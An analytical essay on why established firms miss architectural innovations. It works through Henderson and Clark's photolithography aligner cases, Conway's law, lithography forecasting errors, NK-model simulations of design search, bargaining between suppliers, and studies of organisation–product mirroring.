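The argument does not fully support the thesis. It shows that the designers of connected parts were in contact, but that may be because a sensible design required it. Conway conceded in a note that this step might be trivial, depending on what counts as a meaningful negotiation. He later recalled that the Harvard Business Review rejected the article in 1967 because he hadn't proved his thesis. Datamation, a computing magazine, published it the following year. The software engineer Fred Brooks named the thesis "Conway's law", but researchers did not test it statistically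 until much later.

Conway's remarks on timing are more directly relevant to architectural innovation. Managers need a rough idea of the system before they can divide up the work. Once they have divided it, nobody can effectively pursue certain other designs, because the groups that would have to cooperate have no way to communicate. Similarly, Henderson and Clark's firm organises itself around the dominant design, and the organisation then favours that design. Conway thought the first design was almost never the best one, so he recommended keeping design organisations lean and flexible. He also noticed that the great advances in compilers came when new groups, first university research teams and then independent software houses, entered a field that computer manufacturers had occupied.

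The two accounts differ in what they imply about remedies. In Conway's, the problem is that two groups don't communicate, which a manager could fix by bringing them together. But the fan maker's motor and blade groups already talk every week. A new meeting would not change what they consider worth mentioning, or what they try first when something goes wrong. Henderson and Clark suggested that the cross-department teams then in fashion might be a response to this danger. They also thought that learning about new architectures might require a different kind of organisation and people with different skills.

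### Can a whole industry share a filter?

Communication channels belong mostly to individual firms, but engineers at many firms can share a view of what matters. Henderson describes such a case in her 1995 *Research Policy* paper on the long life of optical lithography. From 1977 onwards, industry experts confidently predicted that machines using X-rays or electron beams would replace aligners using visible light within a few years.

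Their reasoning looked like physics. It started from the chip makers' rule that the depth of focus should be at least three times the resolution. With k, the resist and process factor, equal to 1, the two formulas for a projection system turn this rule into a condition on the lens:

0.5 × wavelength ÷ (numerical aperture)² ≥ 3 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The wavelength cancels, and the numerical aperture can be no larger than 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.167. This happens to be close to the most that a scanner's mirrors could manage anyway. With the lens fixed, only a shorter wavelength could improve the resolution. Experts thought it would be difficult to use wavelengths below about 0.240 microns, which gave a limit of 0.240 ÷ 0.167, or 1.44 microns. (Henderson calls this light the "i-line", a name that properly belongs to light of 0.365 microns. At that wavelength the limit would be about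 2.2 microns.)

So the supposed limit of the technology depended on how much room for error chip makers wanted, which is a fact about their factories. Combining Henderson's formulas without fixing the other numbers makes this plainer. If r is the ratio of depth of focus to resolution that chip makers require, the best resolution is

finest detail = 2 × r × k² × wavelength

The experts' values, with r at 3 and k at 1, give six times the wavelength. The values that leading chip makers had reached by the early 1990s, about 1 for r and 0.8 for k, give 1.28 times the wavelength. That is nearly a fivefold improvement with the same light, while shortening the wavelength from 0.436 to 0.240 microns improves the result by a factor of only 1.8. The factor k enters twice because a better resist sharpens the image and also leaves room for a larger lens. (The full improvement would need a lens with a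 numerical aperture of 0.625. Henderson's figures go up to 0.50, so the lens makers had not yet caught up.)

The experts had left out these interactions between the lens, the resist and the customer's factory. Henderson argues that after years of refining one design, people were so used to their assumptions about all three that they mistook current performance for an absolute limit. For instance, the value of k looked like a constant, but it summarized much poorly understood information about how a particular factory worked.

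By the time of her paper, experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 microns and expected optical machines to drop out of the most advanced production within three or four years. They were wrong again. Donis Flagello of Nikon's American research company later reported in a conference abstract that chip makers were using light from argon fluoride lasers to print features a twentieth of its wavelength, in volume production and for the most critical layers. That wavelength is 0.193 microns, so the features were about 0.01 microns across. Flagello attributed much of this to computational techniques that engineers had combined with the parts of the machine.

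The theory of the technology life cycle also encouraged the forecasters. It holds that a technology passes from infancy through a dominant design to maturity and finally exhaustion. Henderson (1997), in *On the dynamics of forecasting in technologically complex environments*, accepts the cycle as a description of what has already happened but warns that an industry's belief in it can hide the forces behind it. The belief can also become self-fulfilling if firms stop investing in a technology they expect to die. Henderson notes in the earlier paper that if X-ray machines had arrived on schedule, an analyst could have explained the end of optical lithography as a simple consequence of the wavelength of light.

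The depth-of-focus requirement is better evidence of a shared filter than the missed advances in lens design, because it was a working practice that anyone in the industry could have questioned. Nikon and Canon's breakthroughs in lens design took some years to reach their Western rivals, and a forecaster in 1977 could not have looked them up. The failure of electron-beam and X-ray machines does not by itself show that the experts had misjudged optical ones. Looking back on the costly programmes of the 1970s and 1980s to develop these alternatives, Fabian Pease concludes that a new technology has to be ten times better than an established one to displace it. The case for the programmes rested mainly on resolution, and Henderson notes that both kinds of machine were much slower than optical ones.

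The forecasts fit Henderson and Clark's claim that radical change is easier to see. X-ray and electron-beam lithography were plainly different from optical lithography, and they attracted investment and headlines (a trade magazine called X-ray lithography "Optical's heir" in 1983). Meanwhile, experts who were watching for the end of optical lithography underrated the stepper, a rearrangement of optical technology that had been on sale since 1978. But GCA, Nikon and Canon all built steppers in those years, even though most of the industry accepted the forecasts.

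## Why can improving every part separately miss a better whole?

The engineers at Kasper and GCA relied on habits that suited an older machine. But makers without such habits can still miss a better design if each tests only its own part. This follows from simple arithmetic, which applies both to departments of one firm and to separate firms in a market.

Suppose one company supplies the motor for a room fan and another supplies the housing. The current fan has a heavy motor and a heavy housing, and is worth 10, measured as what buyers would pay minus the cost of making it. Making only the motor light would lower the value to 7, because the fan would move less air and still be too heavy to carry. Making only the housing light would lower the value to 6, because the heavy motor would shake the housing. Making both light would produce a portable fan worth 15.

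| | Heavy housing | Light housing |
|---|---|---|
| **Heavy motor** | 10 | 6 |
| **Light motor** | 7 | 15 |

The motor maker tries a light motor in the present fan and sees its value fall from 10 to 7. The housing maker tries a light housing and sees the value fall from 10 to 6. Both reject the change, and both are right about what they tested. If the two parts had no effect on each other, the losses would add up and the portable fan would be worth 3. It is worth 15, and the extra 12 comes from how the light parts work together. Neither test could measure that, however accurate it was, because each changed only one part.

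The present fan is a local optimum, meaning that changing any one part would make it worse, though the right changes to several parts at once would make it better.

### From two parts to ten

With two options for each of two parts, a firm could build all four fans. Each additional part with two options doubles the number of designs, so ten parts give 1,024. Starting from its present design, the firm could change one part in 10 ways, two parts together in 45 ways, three together in 120 ways, and larger groups in many more. A firm that tests only the single changes and finds no improvement will stop with 1,013 designs untried.

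How much this matters depends on how strongly the parts interact. If they don't interact, each change is good or bad regardless of the others, and ten tests are enough to find the best design. At the opposite extreme, changing any part alters how all the others perform, so knowing the value of one design doesn't help predict the value of its neighbours. Each design is then as likely as any of its ten neighbours to be the best of the eleven, so about one design in eleven, or 93 of the 1,024, is a local optimum.

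Suppose that in this extreme case the present design is already better than 90% of the others. The chance that none of the ten single changes improves it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, even though roughly a hundred better designs exist. If the firm also tested all 45 pairs of changes, it would have to build 55 prototypes in total, but the chance of finding no improvement would fall to 0.9⁵⁵, or about 0.3%. If ten separate makers each control one part, none of them can test a pair alone.

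### Starting from a blank sheet

An entrant can compare whole designs and choose a portable fan worth 15 over a heavy one worth 10, because it has no existing fan that changing a single part would make worse.

Even an entrant that changes one part at a time can find the portable fan. Suppose it starts with one of the four designs at random and accepts the first change that helps. If it starts with a light motor in a heavy housing, it may try a light housing next and reach 15, or it may try a heavy motor and get stuck at 10. Averaged over the four starting points, its chance of reaching the portable fan is one in two. With three such entrants, the chance that at least one reaches it is seven in eight. But an entrant that starts by copying the established fan is in the same position as the established makers.

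Levinthal, in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, found the same dependence on starting points in simulated populations of firms. A firm's form at its founding had a lasting effect because it influenced which local optimum the firm later found. Latecomers may also start from a better design than a random one. Querbes and Frenken (2016), in *Evolving user needs and late-mover advantage*, modelled a market in which users ask for more functions over time. Early firms had to trade new functions against the ones their products already performed well. Later firms began searching when more of the functions were known, and typically produced better designs. This advantage was more likely when the technology was complex.

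### The NK model

In most products, some parts interact and others don't. The NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed and management researchers later borrowed, lets a researcher vary how much the parts interact. N is the number of choices in a design, and K is the number of other choices that affect how well each one performs.

Each choice usually has two settings. For each choice, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every combination of its own setting and the settings of the K other choices that affect it. The number is the choice's contribution to any design with that combination, and a design's value is the average of its N contributions. If N is 10 and K is 2, each choice has eight possible contributions, so 80 random numbers determine the values of all 1,024 designs. Changing one choice alters its own contribution and, on average, two others. If K is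 0, a firm can find the best design by improving one choice at a time, but if K is 9, changing any choice alters all ten contributions.

Marengo and Dosi (2005), in *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*, conclude that a decentralised search is unlikely ever to generate the best solution to a complex problem. In their tests with 12 choices, even very little interaction between choices (a very small K) usually meant that nobody could divide the problem into smaller groups of choices and still be sure of solving it.

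They also give an example in which a partial division works. A product has three parts, and its present design is the second best of the eight possible ones. Each of the three single changes makes it worse, but changing the first two parts together produces the best design. If one team handles those two parts and another handles the third, they will always reach the best design eventually, whatever design they start from. So a firm can sometimes escape the trap by putting only the parts that interact under one team. But it is hard to know which parts those are, and Marengo and Dosi point out that finding the ideal division is harder than solving the design problem itself.

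### Dividing the work without knowing what interacts

Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, simulated firms in this position. Each firm had 30 choices, which fell into five groups of six, with strong interactions inside the groups and weak ones between them. The firms did not know this. They divided the choices equally among teams, ranging from one team with all 30 choices to 30 teams with one choice each. In every period, all the teams simultaneously picked one of their own choices at random and changed it if this improved the average contribution of that team's choices.

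A random design is worth 0.5 on average in this model. After 100 periods, averaged over 100 runs, firms with five teams had reached 0.680 and firms with a single team 0.663. The single team was behind mainly because it could test only one change per period, while five teams could test five. By the thousandth period, the single team had reached 0.685. Firms with 30 teams moved up and down between 0.565 and 0.575, because each team ignored how its changes affected the others and so kept undoing their progress. Firms with three or six teams did about as well as firms with five, so small mistakes in the number of teams made little difference.

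Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that designers who are unsure should divide the work too little rather than too much. Their most dramatic comparison exaggerates the difference, because a firm that needs five teams can have at most four too few but as many as 25 too many. In a version of their model where firms could also copy whole groups of choices from each other, each missing team lowered performance by 0.0059 and each extra team by 0.0075, which still favours too few teams, but only modestly. When firms could only copy from each other, having too many teams did less harm than having too few.

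They quote a press account of a real case, Intel's Itanium chip. As many as 500 people worked on it, in groups that each designed one piece without knowing how the pieces would fit together. When a manager first assembled the plan in mid-1996, the chip was too big to manufacture economically. Later, when engineers sped up one module, they disrupted others, and several hundred people might have to rework their designs.

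Even the single team in this simulation, which judged each change by its effect on the whole product, could not have invented the portable fan. It made only one change at a time, so it would have stayed with the heavy fan.

### When the faster search wins

Marengo and Dosi compared two firms searching for the best design in a 12-choice problem that could not be divided without loss. One firm treated every choice separately, while the other could change any number of choices at once. The first firm improved much faster and was well ahead over the first 180 steps, but it soon got stuck. The other firm found the best design, but only after more than 3,000 steps.

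The undivided search found the best design very slowly. Twelve choices give 4,096 designs, and the search took about as long as picking designs at random until the best one turned up. Every additional choice doubles the number of designs, so 30 choices give more than a billion. A firm with a product that size needs some idea of which joint changes are promising, because being able to make any of them is of little use on its own. A firm willing to accept a good design instead of the best can divide the work more finely and finish much sooner.

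Competition may also eliminate the slower firm before its search finds a better design. *The Value and Costs of Modularity* (Brusoni, Marengo and colleagues, 2004) reports a simulation of firms improving a product whose parts fell into independent groups of five. (The paper gives 40 parts and ten groups, which doesn't fit groups of five, so one of these numbers must be wrong.) One set of 100 firms searched one part at a time, another in groups of five, and a third in groups of ten. A firm could change several parts in a group at once, and it kept the change if the whole product improved. After 10,000 steps, every firm that used groups of five had found the best design, and no other firm had.

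But the firms that searched one part at a time were ahead early on. In a second experiment, the simulation replaced the 20 worst firms every 50 steps with new ones that used the methods of the most successful. The one-part method then spread at the expense of the others, even though it did not reliably find the best design. The result presumably depends on how often the weakest firms are replaced. Firms that had grouped the parts correctly would do better in a market that gave weak firms more time.

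Brusoni and colleagues suggest that Rolls-Royce benefited from this kind of speed. They describe its three-shaft jet engine as more modular than its rivals' two-shaft engines, because each compressor can turn at its own best speed. Rolls-Royce adapted one architecture for engines from 42,000 to 115,000 pounds of thrust, while Pratt & Whitney and GE had to develop new engine families for larger aircraft.

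Frequent shocks to the value of designs reverse the advantage. A firm's design can suddenly become a poor one, and the firm then gains more from a large change than from a small one. Brusoni and colleagues found that firms able to change many parts at once did better in these conditions, even if the parts did not interact.

Fang and Kim (2018), in *The power and limits of modularity*, compared Ethiraj and Levinthal's model with the kind of search that Brusoni and colleagues describe. Much of that search's advantage came from changing several choices at once, but this had to be combined with judging results for the whole organisation. For example, a firm might combine the light motor and light housing, but its motor department could still reject the portable fan if it judged the result only by the motor's power.

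The best organisation also depends on the product. Querbes and Frenken (2018), in *Grounding the “mirroring hypothesis”*, used an NK model to study mirroring, a match between an organisation's divisions and those of the product it designs. Organisations with perfect mirroring did well only on products with many components and low complexity, while imperfect mirroring worked better for products with few components and high complexity. An aligner seems closer to the second kind, because its optics, stage and alignment system all constrain one another.

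An NK model usually fixes at the start which choices interact. This seriously limits how well it can explain architectural innovation, because Henderson and Clark were interested in changes to the interactions themselves, such as the new importance of the motor's weight in a portable fan. The four values in the table above include this effect only because whoever wrote them already knew about it. Albert and Siggelkow (2016), in *Architectural Search and Innovation*, simulated firms that search for a new architecture as well as new combinations of components. In the published version, architectural search brought larger improvements the narrower its scope, however complex the product was. If that holds for real products, a firm may do better to rearrange a few links than to redesign everything.

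### Not seeing the change, or not agreeing on it

So far, neither fan maker knows that the portable fan would be worth 15. But two makers could both know about a better design and still fail to agree to build it, which is a different problem with different remedies.

Marengo and Dosi assume that the better of two designs always wins, without error, cost or friction. Even then, a competitive market for each part would not select the parts of a better product, because each of them makes the present product worse when a buyer tries it alone. The market misses the better product because nobody has tried the parts together, not because bargaining failed.

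Now suppose both makers know the value of the portable fan. Each earns 5 from the present fan. With the portable one, the motor maker would earn 11 and the housing maker only 4. Together they would gain 5, but the housing maker would lose 1, so it would refuse. The motor maker can solve this by paying the housing maker any amount between 1 and 6, which leaves both better off. With a payment of 3, for example, the motor maker would gain 3 and the housing maker 2.

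This works if both makers know the figures and can rely on the payment. Suppose the housing maker's loss is equally likely to be 1 or 4, and only the housing maker knows which. It would always accept an offer slightly above 4, leaving the motor maker with a gain of about 2. It would accept an offer slightly above 1 only half the time, leaving the motor maker with a gain of about 5 if it accepts and nothing if it refuses, or about 2.5 on average. So the motor maker makes the low offer, and half the time they miss a deal that would have benefited both.

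Brusoni and colleagues also list hold-up among the costs of dividing work between firms. Suppose the loss is 1 after all, but the housing maker has to spend 2 on new tools before it can make the light housing. The motor maker promises it 4, which covers the loss and the tools and leaves a profit of 1. Once the housing maker has bought the tools, the motor maker could cut the payment to just over 1. The housing maker would still accept, because going back to the old fan would not recover the cost of the tools. If it expects this, it won't buy the tools. An enforceable contract or payment in advance would help, but a contract is hard to write when neither side yet knows what the finished design will require.

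The makers may also disagree in good faith about what the new design is worth. Brusoni and colleagues quote the economist David Teece, who argued in 1976 that firms sometimes need to coordinate just to agree on which estimates to act on, and that vertical integration makes this easier.

Bargaining gets harder as the number of makers grows. If a new design needs the consent of ten makers, any one of them can block it. If each demands 0.6 in return, the total is 6, which is more than the whole gain of 5.

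A side payment can't help makers who haven't noticed the better design, because they don't know what to pay for. Putting both makers under one owner removes the need for payments between firms, but somebody still has to think of testing the light motor and the light housing together. Once an entrant has done this and sells the portable fan, the established makers can buy one, take it apart and see that the combination works. The arithmetic therefore explains why a better design may go undiscovered for years, but not why Kasper examined Canon's finished aligner and still failed to see what made it better.

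## Were the incumbents blind, or did something else defeat them?

Henderson and Clark argue that Kasper's experience with contact aligners kept its engineers from seeing what Canon had done. But an established firm can also lose its lead because it spends too little on the next machine, can't get a good enough lens, or misses a surge of demand in another country. Henderson and Clark grant that other factors contributed to all three failures they describe. They name these factors for Kasper (automatic alignment, volume manufacturing and turnover among top managers) but not for Perkin-Elmer or GCA, so the case for blindness depends on how well the rival explanations account for the failures.

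### How surprising is a run of fallen leaders?

A different firm led each of the five generations of aligner, so the lead changed four times. That could have happened by chance, so it is weak evidence that success in one generation handicaps a firm in the next. *Value Creation in Innovation Ecosystems* (Adner and Kapoor, 2008), a later study of the same industry, reports that about five firms were typically selling machines of a given generation in any one year. If five firms have an equal chance of leading the next generation, the old leader loses its place four times in five. The chance of four changes in a row is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, even if no firm is blind.

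A leader has money, customers and experience, so it ought to do better than that. If it had an even chance of keeping the lead each time, the lead would change hands four times in a row only about 6% of the time. But Henderson and Clark chose this industry partly for its examples of established firms in trouble. If leaders in 20 industries had an even chance each time, there would be about a 72% chance of four changes in a row in at least one industry, and a researcher looking for examples would naturally study that one.

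The incidents inside the firms raise a similar problem. Kasper called Canon's aligner a copy, GCA said the same of Nikon's stepper, and both were wrong. Aligner makers presumably also dismissed some machines that really were poor copies, but few people would mention those to an interviewer asking in 1987 about the industry's successes and failures. Without such cases, we can't tell whether firms that call a rival's product a copy are more likely to fail than firms that don't.

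A fuller comparison would include established firms that coped, and Canon is the obvious candidate because it sold three successive kinds of contact-free aligner. According to *The Other Disruption* (2017), Canon was routinely a few years behind its competitors, but its organisation let its engineers learn from rival machines and rework the architecture as well as the components. The article is less reliable on dates. It says Kasper introduced a contact aligner in 1965, three years before the company existed according to Henderson and Clark. If the description of Canon is right, being established did not by itself prevent a firm from learning a new architecture.

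None of this makes Henderson and Clark's account of Kasper false. They describe a specific mistake and explain why it happened, which nobody could learn from a count of firms that lost the lead. How the industry was selected matters more when someone cites the four changes of leader as evidence that such mistakes usually decide who wins.

### Did they spend too little, or get too little for it?

In one explanation from economics, established firms understand the new product perfectly well but have less to gain from it than entrants do, because it takes sales from their old products. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, describe this loss of existing sales as the focus of economic theory on the subject. But an established firm may also hurry to develop the product before a rival can. Igami (2011), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*,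 treats these two incentives separately, along with any difference in costs between established firms and entrants.

Which force is stronger depends on how good the new product is. Suppose a firm earns 10 a year from its present aligner, and either it or an entrant will be first to develop a better one. Suppose also that customers would still accept the old machine at a lower price. If the entrant developed the better aligner first, the two firms would compete, and each might earn 4. If the established firm developed it first, it would earn 12. Being first is worth 8 to the established firm (12 instead of 4) but only 4 to the entrant, so the established firm has more reason to spend on research.

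If the new machine is instead so good that nobody will buy the old one, winning is worth 15 to either firm and the loser earns nothing. But the established firm collects 10 a year until somebody wins, and faster research would cut that income short. The entrant has no income to lose, so this time it has more reason to spend. Economists call this second kind of innovation radical.

In organisational research, an innovation is radical if it makes a firm's knowledge and ways of working obsolete. Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, used the aligner industry to separate the two explanations named in the title. Both predict that entrants will displace established firms when an innovation is radical, so a researcher who tests only one can get a false result. Researchers can distinguish the two only where an innovation is radical in the sense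 relevant to one explanation but not the other.

According to a reader's summary on AcaWiki of *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*, all the innovations in Henderson's data on aligners were incremental in the economic sense, but some were radical for the organisations that had to build them. The economic classification seems reasonable, since chip makers kept buying contact aligners and scanners for years after steppers appeared. Established firms therefore had the stronger incentive to invest, and Henderson found that they did invest more than entrants. But their research was less productive when an innovation was organisationally radical.

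This agrees with the 1990 paper's statement that established firms nearly always invested heavily in the next generation. The two papers differ mainly in vocabulary, because a change that Henderson and Clark call architectural can be radical in the organisational sense. The title of the 1993 article has also caused some confusion. *The Incumbent's Curse* (2000), in the Journal of Marketing, cites it for the view that incumbents' work on radically new technologies shows both "incompetence" and "underinvestment", but Henderson found heavier spending with poorer results in the aligner industry.

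A firm can also spend heavily on a machine while neglecting the part that matters most, such as Kasper's gap-setting mechanism. The firm's total research spending would not reveal the neglect.

The 1993 article uses the same field study as the 1990 article with Clark, so it isn't an independent test. Henderson first circulated it as an MIT working paper in 1990, the year the article with Clark appeared. Adner and Kapoor list it among earlier studies that judged firms by their market share in a new generation. By that measure, a firm's research would look unproductive if the firm designed an excellent machine but serviced it badly, or if its customers were in the wrong country. Henderson's result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that established firms simply didn't try, but weaker evidence that they failed because they misunderstood the architecture.

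### Waiting for other firms' inventions

An aligner maker depends on products that other firms develop. Adner and Kapoor divide these into components, which the aligner maker builds into its machine, and complements, which the chip maker must add before using the machine. The main components are the lens and the light source, and the main complements are the mask and the resist.

Difficulties with the lens or the resist can hold up a new generation, but Adner and Kapoor expected the two to have opposite effects on the firm that enters first. If the lens is hard to make, the first firm learns how to specify it and fit it into the machine, and its rivals have trouble copying what it has learned. If the resist isn't ready, customers can't yet make full use of the first firm's machine. The firm sells few machines and learns little from making them, which gives its rivals time to catch up.

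To test this, Adner and Kapoor (Strategic Management Journal, 2010) spent 20 months on field research and interviewed more than 30 industry experts. They assembled yearly sales figures for 33 firms from 1962 to 2005. Their nine generations include X-ray and electron-beam machines, and steppers that use different wavelengths of light count as separate generations. To measure difficulty, they searched the trade journal Solid State Technology for articles published up to five years after each generation's launch, and found 56 that discussed 78 problems with lenses, light sources, masks or resists.

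Their estimates imply that when components and complements both caused few problems (one standard deviation below the average), each year of delay in entering a generation reduced a firm's market share by about 10%, for example from 20% of the market to 18%. The reduction was about 27% when components caused many problems (one standard deviation above the average) and complements few, and almost zero in the reverse case. Tuck School of Business' *Upstream, Downstream in an Innovation Ecosystem* likewise reports that serious difficulties with complements eliminated the advantage of moving early.

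A firm that hesitates over a new generation may therefore have good reasons, and is not necessarily blind to its merits. The most striking example came later, with steppers that used light with a wavelength of 0.248 microns. Existing resists could not absorb enough energy at that wavelength, and these machines took 12 years to win the largest share of the market, according to Solid State Technology's *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography*.

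The first steppers, too, needed a new resist that reacted only where light struck it, and a lens built from several precise glass elements. Perkin-Elmer's engineers had to guess how soon other companies would supply the resist. Henderson and Clark fault them for missing how better resists and lenses would work together, but resist is not part of the machine. The chip maker uses resist with the aligner in its own factory, where even a well-organised aligner maker might not see how well the two work together.

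Kasper has no such excuse. Adner and Kapoor found no articles about problems with lenses, light sources, masks or resists for the proximity aligner, and they conclude that only the aligner makers themselves faced major challenges. Kasper was not waiting for anyone. (Solid State Technology also reports that proximity printing had the largest share of sales within a year of its launch, whereas Henderson and Clark say that proximity aligners came into wide use only in the late 1970s. Both could be right if the sales figures include machines like Kasper's, which could print in proximity mode but seldom did.)

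### Was it a handicap to be established?

Adner and Kapoor also estimated the effect of having sold an earlier generation, although this wasn't their main question. In their fullest model, that experience cut a firm's market share roughly in half, which seems to support Henderson and Clark. But the model adjusts for lasting differences between firms, so the estimate comes from comparing a firm's first generation with its later ones. A firm is more likely to reach a second generation if its first went unusually well, and an unusually good result is hard to repeat, so some of the decline would appear even if experience did no harm.

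Another estimate uses each firm's total market share over the whole life of a generation and does not adjust for lasting differences between firms. By this measure, established firms had about a third less share than entrants. The estimate rests on only 64 cases and is very uncertain. The true effect could be anywhere from a loss of four-fifths of a firm's share to a gain that more than doubles it.

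Neither estimate isolates architectural change, because both combine all nine generations, including some that mainly used a shorter wavelength in a familiar kind of stepper. If architectural knowledge was the problem, established firms should have done worst where the links between components changed most, but Adner and Kapoor did not test for that. They also did not measure how hard each new machine was to design, which is where an architectural difficulty would show.

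Adner and Kapoor found that firms that made their own lenses had market shares about 50% higher than other firms in their simplest model. This advantage grew as a generation of aligners aged. They explain that technical uncertainty fades over time, but a supplier can still try to renegotiate its terms once the aligner maker depends on it. The result fits GCA's defeat by Nikon, which made its own lenses and stopped selling them to other firms. But Perkin-Elmer's case is a reason not to rely on the result too much, because Perkin-Elmer was an optical company and still lost the stepper market to GCA.

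### Japanese demand and American service

American firms supplied nearly 90% of the world's lithography equipment in the late 1970s and less than 20% by the late 1980s. Pieczulewski attributes this collapse to rapid growth in chip making, particularly in Japan, and to customers' belief that American suppliers were unresponsive to their requests. Chip makers everywhere were also finding lithography equipment too difficult to build themselves, so more of them had to buy it. Nikon and Canon already had the technical skills, and they gained indirectly from a research programme that Japan's trade ministry organised. Pieczulewski rejects the claim, popular with some Western politicians, that Japan targeted the industry or made a concerted effort to keep foreign firms out.

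Between 1982 and 1989, world sales of lithography and associated equipment rose from $415 million to $1.2 billion, while American sales fell only from $240 million to $215 million. (These figures give American shares of 58% and 18%, slightly lower than the 62% and 21% that Pieczulewski reports beside them.) If American firms had kept their 58% share, they would have sold almost $700 million of equipment in 1989. They lost their position mainly by failing to win new business, much of which was in Japan.

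Demand explains why there was so much new business to win and why a supplier close to Japanese factories was well placed to win it. It doesn't explain why buyers preferred the newcomers' machines. A chip maker equipping a new factory has little reason to choose an inferior aligner just because the seller used to lead the market, so the sales figures could reflect better machines, better service, or both.

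Japanese competition also can't explain why one American firm displaced another. Perkin-Elmer's scanner overtook the contact aligners of Cobilt and Kasper, and GCA's stepper then took the lead from Perkin-Elmer. These firms were subject to the same trade policy and could sell to the same customers. The trade explanation fits only the last change of leader well, from GCA to Nikon, though trade may also have contributed to Canon's success with the proximity aligner.

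Poor service may itself be a symptom of the blindness that Henderson and Clark describe. Kasper blamed its customers' processing for the faults of its proximity aligner. Its engineers thought this diagnosis was correct, but the customers could reasonably have called the company unresponsive.

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School proposed another explanation, that firms neglect a new design because their existing customers don't want it yet. Adner and Kapoor think this doesn't apply to aligners, because aligner makers sold every new generation to existing customers, who paid much more for better performance on the measures they already used.

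### How much each explanation can carry

Nobody has data that would divide the failures into percentages, but the explanations are not equally plausible for each firm.

Kasper's misunderstanding of the architecture best explains why its proximity aligner failed. The machine needed no inventions from other firms, Kasper was early to sell one, and customers had told the company about the fault years before Canon's aligner became popular. It is less certain that this mistake also destroyed the company. Even with a perfect gap-setting mechanism, Kasper would have had trouble with automatic alignment and factory management, and would have had to compete with Perkin-Elmer's scanner.

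The evidence that Perkin-Elmer was blind is a short report about a forecast. The company's engineers were right about the individual components but wrong about their combined effect, which depended partly on resists that other companies made. A shortage of research money is an unlikely cause, given Henderson's finding about established firms in general, and trade cannot explain a loss to GCA. The engineers' misjudgment probably contributed, but the report is too brief to show whether a newcomer's engineers would have done better.

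GCA's defeat has the most explanations. Nikon had better lenses and a growing home market, American suppliers had a reputation for poor service, and GCA had few engineers responsible for the links between components. Any of these could have reduced GCA's sales. Even if GCA had reorganised its engineers as soon as it saw Nikon's machine, it would still have needed a lens as good as Nikon's and a way to win orders from Japanese chip makers.

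## Does the pattern hold in other industries, and who escapes it?

Henderson and Clark studied a single industry, but researchers have since looked for similar patterns in products from air conditioners to spreadsheets. Most tested one premise of the theory, that organisations and their products come to match each other. Far fewer asked whether a firm that closely matches its product suffers when the architecture changes.

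### How often do organisations match their products?

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each have one task in a project, and Bob's task depends on Alice's. Mirroring means that Alice and Bob have a tie that helps them coordinate, such as regular conversations, a shared workplace or a common employer, while Carol needs no such tie. *The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) uses this example to introduce a review of 142 studies. In 68 of them, researchers measured whether ties between people matched the dependencies between their tasks.

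| What the researchers studied | Clear match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole industries over time** | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| **Work inside one firm** | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| **Buyers and suppliers** | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| **How firms manage knowledge** | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| **Alliances and consortia** | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **Open collaborative projects** | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Excluding the open projects, 35 of 50 studies (70%) found a clear match and four found none. The match was weaker in alliances and in studies of how firms manage knowledge. Firms in these studies often invested in technologies outside their own tasks, so they knew about more than they made. Colfer and Baldwin call this partial mirroring.

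The 70% can't be taken as an estimate for firms in general, because Colfer and Baldwin began by searching 19 journals for terms such as "modularity" and "product architecture", which favours researchers who already suspected a connection. They also had to judge whether each study showed a match. The cause can't be inferred from a match alone, since managers can divide up a firm to suit its product, or a firm's divisions can influence what it designs.

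Most of the open projects developed software, and more than half showed no match. In FreeBSD, an operating system, developers in different parts of the world changed the same module on the same day. Contributors can read the whole program, change it and see the result at once. Colfer and Baldwin argue that this lets people coordinate by inspecting the product, with much less need to talk to each other or divide the work by module.

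### How far does a change spread through a program?

Software also allows a more exact test, because a computer can list every link between the parts of a program. *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) compared pairs of programs that did the same job. A loose community of volunteers, working in many countries with no formal boss, wrote one program in each pair, and a firm or a small, close-knit team wrote the other. If products copy the organisations behind them, the volunteers' programs should be more modular.

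A program consists of many source files, and one file depends on another if it uses that file to carry out some task. MacCormack and colleagues illustrate their measure with six files. File A uses B and C, B uses D, C uses E, and E uses F. If a programmer changes F, then E may need to change too, then C, then A, so the change can reach four files including F itself. No other file uses A, so a change to A can reach only A.

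Counting the same way for all six files gives 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, a total of 15. If every change could reach every file, the total would be 36. The propagation cost is the actual total divided by this maximum, 15/36, or about 42%. On average, a change to a randomly chosen file could affect 42% of the program.

The arrangement of the links matters as much as their number. If the example's five links ran from each of the other five files directly to F, the total would be 11 and the propagation cost 31%. If they formed a single chain from A to F, the total would be 21 and the propagation cost 58%.

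| Type of program | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal finance** | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% |
| **Word processor** | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% |
| **Spreadsheet** | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% |
| **Operating system** | Linux, 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% |
| **Operating system of similar size** | Linux (later version), 7.2% | XNU, 24.8% |
| **Database** | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% |

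The volunteers' program had the lower propagation cost in all five pairs, which would have a one in 32 chance of happening if organisation made no difference. MacCormack and colleagues say that the differences reach a factor of eight, but the largest difference within a pair is a factor of about six, for the finance programs. The only comparison that gives a factor close to eight is between StarCalc and Linux, which do different jobs.

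Gnumeric has by far the highest propagation cost among the volunteers' programs, so the researchers looked at who had written it. One person had made almost 40% of the changes, and four people had made about 70%. In Apache, an open-source web server with a propagation cost below 1%, no one had made more than 7%. Gnumeric's developers were therefore less loosely coupled than they seemed. This supports the hypothesis, though the researchers looked for an explanation only after noticing the odd result.

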